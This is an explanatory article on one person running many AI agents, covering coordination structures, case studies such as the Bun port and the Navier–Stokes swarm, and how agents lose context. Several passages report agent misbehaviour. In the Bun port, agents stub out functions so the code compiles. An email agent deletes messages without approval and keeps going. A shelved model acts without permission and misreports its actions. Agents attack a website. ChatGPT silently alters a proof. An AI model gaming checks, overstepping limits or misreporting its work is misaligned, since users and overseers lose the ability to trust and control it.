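# Managing Long-Running Groups of AI Agents: Context and the Cognitive Load on Human Operators

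## What it means for one person to run many AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out through a software tool and reading the result. In 2025 a growing number of programmers began to run several agents at once, each on its own task, and by 2026 some kept dozens running for days. The operator is the person who starts the agents, directs them and is responsible for what they produce. Engineers and psychologists had studied people in a comparable position, in charge of robots and other automation, long before language models existed.

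Most of what is known about operators of AI agents comes from programming. In early 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised an analysis of the actions that agents took through the public interface of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Software engineering made up nearly half of those actions, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

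### One session, then three

Suppose a programmer has three tickets, each a written request for one change to a program. Customers with an accented letter in their password cannot log in, a monthly sales report takes ten minutes to load, and a help page describes buttons that no longer exist. She opens three windows, starts an agent in each, and gives each agent a different ticket.

In the first window, the model receives the text of the ticket and a list of the tools it may use. It responds with a command to search the code for the word "password". An ordinary program called the harness runs that command, adds the output to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model. The model then opens a file, changes two lines and runs the tests, which fail, so it changes a third line. This loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of another command.

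Each window holds one session, which is a continuous run of one agent with its own instructions and history. The same model may power all three sessions, but information from one reaches the others only through a person or a shared file.

Ten minutes later the second session stops. The agent has found that the sales report is slow because it includes closed accounts. It asks whether anyone still needs them, because the answer isn't in the code. The programmer is halfway through reading the change to the login page. She has to notice the question, remember what the second ticket was about and find the answer, perhaps by asking a colleague in sales. By the time she gets back to the login page, the third agent has finished and is also waiting for her.

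Agents seem to spend much of their time waiting for human input. At Anthropic, they spent around 80 per cent of session time this way, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an account of *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The study drew on the company's internal records, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. The figure may include finished sessions left open overnight, so not all of it is necessarily lost work.

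The history of a session matters because it is the model's only record of what it has done. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only the text it is given, and the context window limits how much text it can take in at once. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The software engineer Simon Willison wrote in March 2026 that the largest windows held around 1,000,000 tokens and that benchmarks frequently show better results below 200,000. Instructions, file contents, test output and the model's own messages all take up room, so an agent that works for hours can fill even a large window.

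An agent can save room in its window by starting a second agent. Suppose the login problem involves every place where the program compares two pieces of text. The agent could read forty files into its own window to find them, or it could start a subagent, an agent with a fresh window and one narrow task, to read the files and return a list of the five places that matter. The agent that divides the work and collects the results is the lead agent, and its window grows by a few lines instead of forty files. However, the lead agent never receives anything the subagent read but left out of its answer.

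### Side by side, under a lead, or in a swarm

The three tickets are an example of independent sessions. The operator divides the work and is the only link between the agents. If the first agent renames a function that the second relies on, neither can find out about the conflict until something breaks or she steps in. But she can see everything, at least in principle, because each session has its own window and readable history. Willison described a simple case from November 2025, when he had six terminal windows open in a grid, all running the same prompt against six different software projects. The projects were separate, so the agents had little need to exchange information.

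With a lead agent and subagents, the operator talks to the lead agent and mostly sees what it reports. She may not choose how many subagents there are. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to brainstorm and choose a topic for his newsletter, One Useful Thing, and it started three agents. When he described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen.

Such a structure can have several layers. In January 2026, the software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents for close to a week to build a web browser. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The agents wrote over a million lines of code. Outsiders then noticed that the project's automatic build was failing and that its build instructions were missing. Cursor soon added the instructions, and Willison got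 a working browser window with visible glitches. The number of lines written, which is easy to report up a hierarchy, was a poor guide to whether the program ran.

Agents in a swarm coordinate partly among themselves, by exchanging messages or by reading and writing shared files. The operator sees the goal she set, the results, and as many of the messages and file changes as she has time to read, which in a large swarm is very few. In the mathematical run on the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI announced in September 2026, the agents sent about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. A person reading one message per second without sleeping would need about a month to read them all.

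Developers use the terms for these arrangements loosely. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the model Kimi K2.5, advertised an "agent swarm" of up to 100 subagents, but a single model creates the subagents and assigns their work, so by the definitions used here it is a lead agent with many subagents. Cursor's hierarchy was also called a swarm. It helps to classify these systems by how information gets from one agent to another, whether through the operator, through a lead agent, or directly. Real projects often mix these routes, since an operator can run three independent sessions that each start their own subagents.

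### Supervisory control

The operator's role is a form of supervisory control, an older term that the engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to establish. The person sets goals for an automatic system, lets it act, watches what it does and intervenes when necessary. A pilot using autopilot, for example, enters a heading and an altitude, lets the autopilot move the control surfaces, and watches the instruments in case she has to take over. She remains responsible for all of the flying, although the autopilot does most of it.

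People can use supervisory control with a coding agent to varying degrees. At one extreme, the operator approves every command before the harness runs it, which is close to doing the work by hand. At the other, she lets the session run and interrupts when something looks wrong. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appear to move towards the second style as they gain experience. The Decoder reported that new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, and supervisory control describes the new strategy well. However, experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which more goes wrong, and people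 who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

In the same data, agents at the start of 2026 ran unattended for a median of about 45 seconds per work step. The longest one in a thousand steps lasted more than 45 minutes, a threshold that had nearly doubled in three months.

An agent is harder to check on than an autopilot. An autopilot holds a number that the pilot has chosen, and the pilot can see on a few dials whether it is doing so. An agent's goal is a paragraph of ordinary language that can be interpreted in more than one way, and the operator has to read many pages of text and code to find out what state the agent is in.

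### Arranging the work and following it

A person running many AI agents has to coordinate and monitor them. Coordination means dividing up the work, deciding which agent gets which information, keeping the agents from interfering with one another, and combining their results. Monitoring means following the work closely enough to know whether it is going well. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one person doing both.

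Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 he had Claude agents translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out tasks to agents. At the peak, about 64 agents were running at once. In the basic loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents had their own context windows and received only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning. Their instructions were to assume the code was wrong.

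Much of the coordination happened before any code was written. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old language should map to the new one, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide for the other agents. He tried the loop on three files before running it on all 1,448, but it still went wrong within two minutes. The agents shared one working folder, and one ran a command that set aside all unfinished changes in it, including the other agents' changes. Another agent restored them, and then a further command discarded unfinished changes. Sumner had the loop rewritten to forbid such commands, and he later split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own working copy.

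For most of the 11 days, he monitored the agents by reading what the workflows produced. He found that agents told to make the code compile were replacing troublesome functions with empty ones and writing long comments to excuse the workarounds. He added a rule for the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. He used what he learned from monitoring to coordinate the agents rather than repair the functions himself, because the agents were at times writing about 1,300 lines a minute, too fast for anyone to correct by hand.

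Sumner read a lot of the code with the old and new versions side by side, but the change he merged added more than a million lines, and his confidence in it came largely from Bun's existing tests. These make over a million checks, and because they are written in a third language, they applied to the new version exactly as they had to the old. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, faults that the old version did not have, all since fixed. The model use before the merge would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

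The case is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that was not yet on sale; he discloses both. He also had a finished program to copy and a test suite to check the result automatically, and he had known the code since he started writing it in 2021. An operator whose agents are drafting a policy or designing a new product has none of these aids, including a test suite to help her monitor their work.

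### How large the groups have become

The largest published figure for ordinary work is for a whole company rather than one person. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes how the company tracks its own use of agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000. Automatic monitors check what these agents do, and about 50 high-priority cases a week go to humans.

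The figure cannot show how many agents one employee directs. The October study by Wilmers and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. By August 2026, the interactive agents that employees direct were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and 19 hours in research departments, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Agents can run through the night, so a six-to-one ratio in hours does not mean that an employee runs six agents at once. The ratio comes from a company that builds agents and encourages its staff to use them, and most workplaces probably have a much lower one.

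### Two limited memories

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents can produce. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer who described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". According to Business Today, setting up, directing and supervising agents took up 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22 per cent the following spring.

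Memory is as much of the difficulty as attention. The agents and the operator all have to keep track of the work, but an agent can hold only what fits in its context window, and a person can keep only so much in mind. What one of them learns does not automatically reach the others. If the programmer with the three tickets hears that the company is about to stop using passwords, the first agent will keep fixing the password check until she tells it. If the third agent finds a sign that the missing buttons were removed by accident, but mentions it only in the middle of a long history she never opens, she will approve a help page that describes the fault as intended behavior.

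Willison gave a small example in February 2026. He had lost an entire feature. He was sure he had had it the day before, but he could not find which of his many working copies it was in. He had built it in a temporary folder, which vanished when his computer crashed. The full record was still in the agent's session logs, where neither he nor any running agent was looking, and Claude Code could rebuild the feature from them.

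Senior engineers who lead teams may have an advantage in running many agents. Gergely Orosz points out in *New trend* that they already keep track of several colleagues' work, review all of it and cope with constant interruption. They were also the only people he had heard of using parallel agents successfully. The advantage is a conjecture, since Orosz was writing in 2025 and drawing on conversations. Armin Ronacher, one of the experienced engineers he asked, had cut back on parallel agents: "it's only so much my mind can review!"

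Mollick is more optimistic about the other task. He had expected people to need years to learn how to organise groups of agents, but he now argues in One Useful Thing that the models have largely learned to do it themselves. He may well be right about coordination. But an operator who lets a lead agent or a swarm divide the work doesn't know from the start how it is divided, and has to read afterwards to find out which agent did what and on what assumptions.

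## How work is divided and coordinated among agents

Decomposition means splitting a job into tasks that separate agents can carry out. How much time it saves depends on how the tasks are related. A dependency exists when one task needs the result of another, so one agent has to wait. Interference happens when two agents don't need each other's results but change the same thing, such as a file, and spoil each other's work.

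### Five tickets

The programmer with three tickets now receives two more. Her colleagues want the login page to lock an account after five wrong passwords, and they want an automatic test of the totals in the new, faster sales report. Suppose an agent needs the following times.

| Ticket | Agent's time | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Accept accented letters in passwords | 30 minutes | Edits the login file |
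| Lock accounts after five wrong passwords | 30 minutes | Edits the login file |
| Speed up the sales report | 40 minutes | None |
| Test the totals in the new report | 20 minutes | Needs the finished report |
| Correct the help page | 20 minutes | None |

One agent would take 140 minutes. Two agents would take 80 minutes, with one doing the help page and both login tickets while the other does the report and then its test. A third agent could take over the help page, which would cut the time to 60 minutes.

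A fourth agent would not save any time, because the report and its test have to be done one after the other and together take an hour. The fourth agent could start on the account lock while another agent is still fixing the passwords, but then someone would have to combine two versions of the login file, and the programmer would still be waiting for the test.

To get below an hour, she has to break up both pairs. If she writes down exactly which totals the report must show, an agent can write the test from her description while another agent works on the report. If she also accepts ten minutes of work to combine the login files, four agents can finish in about 40 minutes. This plan requires her to do some thinking in advance, and the test will be useless if her description is wrong.

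All this counts only the agents' time. Suppose she needs 15 minutes to review each change. She can then finish her last review after 100 minutes with two agents, and after 95 with either three or four. Willison (2025) describes the same bottleneck in reviewing in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*. He was sceptical of parallel agents at first because even one could produce code faster than he could review it.

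### Separate copies of the work

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a program that records every change. With Git, each agent can have its own branch, which is a separate line of changes, and its own worktree, which is a folder holding that branch's files. The agents on the two login tickets can then edit the login file at the same time without overwriting each other's work.

This only postpones the interference until someone merges the branches. Git automatically combines edits to different parts of a file and reports a conflict when both agents changed the same lines. It doesn't detect conflicts between lines in different places, as with the renamed function. Tests may catch such a conflict, or it may go unnoticed until a customer runs into it.

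In this arrangement, the operator assigns the tasks, decides the order in which to merge the branches, and either resolves conflicts or tells an agent to do it. Osmani (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, treats a merge conflict as a sign that the operator divided the work badly. He makes each agent solely responsible for one pull request (a set of changes submitted for review), and he splits the work differently if two agents might touch the same files. When several tasks depend on the same code, a person leads the first change to it and the agents build on the result. He runs four or five agents in the background on simple and moderately difficult tasks, and works closely with another three to five on design questions and delicate work.

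An operator often lacks the knowledge assumed in the table of tickets. For example, she may not find out that the account lock touches the login file until an agent opens it. Willison passes on programmer Josh Bleecher Snyder's trick of sending out a scout, which means giving an agent a hard task, with no intention of keeping its code, to see which files it changes. Willison also favours parallel tasks that leave nothing to merge, such as finding out whether two libraries work together or where a program sets its cookies.

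### A lead agent with workers

An operator can also let a lead agent divide the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this approach in Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. The lead agent makes a plan and starts subagents, typically three to five, which search for different parts of the answer at the same time. Once they have all returned their findings, the lead agent either starts more subagents or combines the findings into a report. Another agent then matches the report's claims to their sources.

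The quality of the lead agent's instructions mattered a great deal. An early version of the lead agent might tell its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The engineers found that each subagent needed an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Early agents also started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question, so the engineers specified in the prompt how many to use, with one agent to find a fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

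In this system, the operator asked the question and judged the answer, while the lead agent assigned the work and had to reconcile contradictory findings. But the lead agent divided the work by rules that people had written and revised after watching it fail. It also had to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish, so it couldn't redirect one that had misunderstood its task, and a single slow search could hold up the rest.

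### A shared task queue

A task queue is a list from which agents take work. An agent claims the next free task so that no other agent starts it. The agent then does the task, marks it as finished and returns for another. In the five-ticket job, the entry for the test would include a note that nobody may start it before the report is finished.

Agents don't need to be assigned particular tasks, and a slow agent doesn't hold up unrelated ones, but someone has to decide what goes on the list. For Sumner's loops the list was the files of Bun, while in Cursor's browser project planner agents wrote the tasks.

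Agents that have claimed different tasks from a queue can still edit the same code, so the queue usually needs to be combined with a separate copy of the code for each agent and some check on the merged result. The operator, or a lead agent acting for her, has to deal with tasks that stall, for example because an agent crashed while holding one or because two tasks are each waiting for the other.

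### Messages between peers

When agents can message one another freely, they can divide the work without anyone assigning it. One agent announces what it is trying, others pick different parts or object, and they settle disagreements by argument. But the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five agents form 10 pairs and 10,000 form nearly 50 million. Agents that read every message would have little room for anything else, and Anthropic found that even its early research agents distracted each other with excessive updates.

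The operator sets the goal and decides when to stop. She has no lead agent to ask how the whole job is going unless she appoints one to read the messages for her.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 working alone. Teams did best on broad questions that could be split into independent searches. For example, when asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the search and found the correct answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

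The team also used far more computing. Anthropic estimated that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens, which Anthropic itself gives as the main reason such systems work. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams at the time, because fewer coding tasks can run in parallel.

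A fairer test of the division of labour gives a single agent and a team the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this across 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the simplest, agents worked independently and a final step combined their answers. The others were a lead agent with workers, peers who debated until they agreed, and a hybrid in which the workers under a lead agent could also message each other. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total number of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

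| Tasks | Change in success with a team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Repairing faults in software | −15% to −2% |
| Work at a computer's command line | −19% with a lead agent, +2% with independent agents |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, a single agent averaged 0.349 and a lead agent with workers averaged 0.631. The team could examine several kinds of evidence about a company at once, while the single agent went from news to official filings and ran out of steps before it had covered enough. In Minecraft, the single agent scored 0.568 and the independent agents 0.170. To build a wall, an agent had to look up the recipe, move the stone and craft the wall, which took three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent,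 an inventory check to another, even though all the agents could already see the inventory, and the only necessary work to a third.

Kim and colleagues reported coordination overhead, relative to a single agent, of 58 per cent for independent agents, 263 per cent for debating peers, 285 per cent for a lead agent with workers and 515 per cent for the hybrid. In financial analysis, the hybrid scored slightly lower than the lead agent with workers, despite the extra messages.

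They also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks, since there is less left to gain and coordination still takes effort. There are exceptions, such as the office tasks, where single agents completed 63 per cent and debating peers still did slightly better. The statistical model behind this finding accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in results, although it correctly predicted the best structure for 87 per cent of the cases the researchers had held back to test it.

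The study reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a lead agent. These figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Directly comparing how often teams and single agents failed gives a much smaller ratio, about 1.1 to 1.3. The independent agents were also at a disadvantage because the final step joined their answers without comparing them. A programmer running separate sessions can read the answers and notice when two disagree.

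The models in the study date from 2025 or before, and the two sets of programming tasks contained only 20 problems each. The study also fixed the budget, whereas operators often use several agents because they are willing to pay more to finish sooner. Anthropic cut the time for complex research by up to 90 per cent by running agents and their tools in parallel.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines team size. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which warns that adding people to a late project makes it later. In a set of application-building tasks, the number of tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose again, while the total kept rising. The team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent is not necessarily the fastest or the one that produces the best program.

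The best evidence on coding runs that last days still comes from a few cases. Cursor's browser and the Bun port show that dozens or hundreds of agents can produce a very large program, but neither project has a single-agent run for comparison.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The best-known success of a swarm came in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI announced on 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that its agents had proved that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

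The run began on 1 September, after a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI was training a new model that was unusually good at mathematics, and its researchers decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems, a few other important problems and some easier ones. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. The agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

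The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that smooth flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. The researchers gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so parts of the swarm were trying to prove opposite claims.

One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. The researchers were surprised when nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. They took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to start from. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

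They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and sent them to the others in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached its result on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step.

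The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 48,000 for each of their 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, each would have sent about three messages an hour. So the agents seem to have spent most of their effort on their own attempts and contacted each other fairly infrequently. They produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that company executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

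The controversy concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, whose work started the rumour. They turned out to have solved a different version of the Euler problem, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had solved it first. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

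By late November 2026 the theorem looked secure, but there was less confidence in the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that the two don't match. At one step, for example, the written proof claims a bound that requires four additional derivatives of a function, and the closest result in Lean requires five. At another, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. They argue that a successful check of the Lean version is not evidence that the reasoning in the written proof is correct, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

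In one example, they gave ChatGPT a true statement about a polynomial with a faulty proof and asked it to write that proof in Lean. ChatGPT corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean accepted the result could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in an approved outlet and a wait of at least two years before the institute will consider a solution for the prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

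Alpöge and Buckmaster have since made the stronger claim that a fluid can break down with no outside force, in a 79-page paper posted on 20 November. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two mathematicians had not yet released.

### Is organising agents becoming the models' own job?

Mollick argued in One Useful Thing in October 2026 that organising agents is no longer the hard part. He based this view on the history of AI, his own experience, the Navier–Stokes run and a theory of what management is for.

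Better models with more computing power tend to outperform methods that people design by hand, a pattern AI researchers call the Bitter Lesson. For example, people built elaborate systems to supply models with the right information, and then the models learned to look for it themselves. Long chains of prompts also became much less useful once models could plan the steps.

Mollick thinks the same has now happened to organisation, and his experience is consistent with that. In 2025 Anthropic had to tell its lead agent how many subagents to use for a question, whereas Codex chose to use three for his newsletter without any instruction from him. But OpenAI's engineers may have built rules into Codex that he can't see. He also doesn't report whether the three agents picked a better topic than one agent would have.

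The Navier–Stokes run gives him less support than he suggests. He describes the problem as apparently solved by AI alone, with little structure beyond a few groups and one change of direction. Nobody could have instructed each of 10,000 agents, and the agents evidently managed without it. But the change of direction put more agents on the right problem and gave them the Euler result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that people and models produced the result together. The researchers made few decisions, but they were the ones a head of research would make, so the run is better evidence that a swarm can do without middle managers than that it can do without a head of research.

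Mollick theorises that much of management exists because organisations consist of people, who have their own goals, keep information to themselves and find that communicating takes effort. Agents don't compete for promotion, but their information is still scattered across context windows, and communication still adds overhead, as Kim and colleagues measured. Tasks can also depend on or interfere with each other whether people or agents do them. For example, two agents that rewrite the same login file will collide however cooperative they are.

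*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view to Mollick's. It argues that engineers should learn from research on firms, which can become either more or less efficient as they grow, and should weigh the benefits of each extra agent against its drawbacks.

Mollick also concedes that conflicting goals remain a problem. He mentions the Hugging Face incident, in which agents organised themselves to attack a website, and a model that OpenAI shelved because it had acted without permission in testing and misreported its actions. Misreporting matters for coordination as well as safety, because a lead agent may divide the remaining work based on a worker's false report.

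Even if the Navier–Stokes agents had organised everything themselves, searching for a mathematical proof tolerates failed attempts unusually well. One success among thousands of attempts is enough, and a computer can check the logic. Failed attempts cost money but do no damage, and nobody has to combine them with the successful one. A single agent also has very little chance of solving such a problem, so under the 45 per cent rule there is no reason to expect that adding agents would worsen performance.

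The success seems to extend to other mathematics. In October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Millennium problems. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that on 10 November a committee of five physicists, convened by OpenAI, said it was satisfied with that proof. Mint credits the proof to one of OpenAI's unreleased models, so it is unclear whether a swarm was involved and, if so, who organised it.

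Mollick says he doesn't know how well self-organising agents handle the long, routine tasks that fill most of an organisation's time. In such work nearly every result has to fit with the others, as the changes to the login file do, and a mistake can stay in use for years. The closest published case is probably the Bun port, where the agents discarded each other's changes until Sumner had the rules changed. Newer models may avoid this problem. Mollick is probably right already about work that splits easily and can be checked automatically. For other work, nobody has yet published a comparison of self-organising agents with agents that follow a person's plan over months of the same ordinary tasks.

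## How a single agent keeps and loses context over a long run

When an agent fills its context window, it has to continue with only part of its history. The information it still has depends on how the harness shortens that history and on what the agent wrote down.

### What fills the window

The window of the agent speeding up the sales report starts with about 10,000 tokens (the figures here are invented), made up of general instructions from the harness, descriptions of its tools and the ticket. The agent reads eight files, which add 40,000 tokens, and runs the tests a dozen times, which adds 60,000 more, mostly lists of tests that passed. Its own reasoning adds another 30,000. Only about 20 of these 140,000 tokens hold the answer to the question it asked earlier, which was that the auditors need the closed accounts, so the report has to include them until the audit ends.

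Models fill their context windows at very different rates. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave several models long tasks, such as reproducing a machine-learning paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. The median tool result was 918 characters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini also took about half as many steps as Opus, but it often stopped early.

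Some material never needs to enter the context window. A talk page from the conference AI Engineer (2026) describes agents that write a short program to make a series of tool calls, so that only the final result reaches the model. Agents can also load the detailed instructions for a type of task only when that task comes up.

### Why fitting in the window is not enough

Developers often test long windows by hiding one sentence in a long document and asking about it. Models score almost perfectly, partly because the question and the hidden sentence tend to share words. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports harder versions of this test on 18 models. In one, the hidden sentence was the best writing tip someone had received from a college classmate, and the document also contained near misses, such as the best tip from a professor. One near miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and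 the effect was larger in longer documents.

Chroma also asked models 306 questions about chat histories, giving them either a full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with only the passages. Letting models reason before answering improved both scores but didn't eliminate the difference. Chroma works on retrieval, the selection of relevant passages for a model, so the result suits its business. But it published the test code, and its tests keep the question's difficulty constant as the input length changes, which many earlier tests did not.

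An agent's history contains many entries that closely resemble the one it needs. After the sales-report agent has run the tests a dozen times, eleven outdated results look almost exactly like the current one.

The number of turns matters as well as the number of tokens. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared simulated conversations that gave the details of a task over several messages with ones that gave the whole task at once. All 15 models did worse over several messages, with an average drop that the paper gives as both 39 and 35 per cent. The models became somewhat less capable and much less consistent, and they didn't recover once they had gone wrong. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it, and reports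 a method that reduces the drop considerably.

Newer models seem to handle long contexts better. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was substantially better than its predecessor at finding information in them. Salle and colleagues let histories grow to various limits between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens before shortening them, and the choice of limit made no measurable difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Either longer histories did little harm, or the harm cancelled out the benefit of shortening them less often. Both models have windows of about a million tokens, so neither was tested with a nearly full window.

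### Four ways to lose a fact

A fact may never enter the context. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. One result it describes is that a later session would see how much already existed and declare the whole project finished. Presumably nothing in that session's context listed what was still missing.

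Compaction can also drop information the agent had. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "it lost my original instruction", she said in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails. Messages from her phone didn't stop it, so she ran to the computer and shut it down there. When she later asked whether it remembered her rule, it said yes. That isn't evidence that the agent had kept the rule, because her question restated it.

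Sometimes a model fails to use a fact that is in its context window. In one of Chroma's tests, a user asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the day she planted her tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, although both were there.

Finally, a fact can be out of date. Suppose the sales-report agent saved a note that closed accounts must stay in the report, but the audit that required this ended last week. An agent that reads the note today will follow a restriction that no longer applies. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of memory systems that only added entries. After earlier facts were reversed, agents with these systems did worse than agents with no memory. Removing the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate.

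A larger context window helps mainly by delaying compaction, when the agent has to discard some of its context. It doesn't supply missing facts or update outdated ones, and it may make it harder for the agent to find a fact it has overlooked.

### What compaction keeps

In the usual form of compaction, the harness waits until the history reaches a set limit, often 90 to 95 per cent of the context window. It then asks the model to summarise its work and starts a new history with that summary. The full history may still be on disk, but the agent no longer works from it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that working from the full history would mean compacting all of it again for every query.

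Progress on the task tends to survive compaction. In experiments by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions, but GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, began to decline after about eight. When reproducing papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with compaction at 260,000 or more. The researchers suggest that agents do well on such benchmarks because their work is in files they can reread. The experiments covered only a few tasks, with two runs of each configuration.

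Rules are lost more easily. An agent rebuilding a program received three rules against cheating once, at the start: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original program. The table gives the average number of these rules missing from the summary, across three models.

| Compaction | Rules missing, out of three |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

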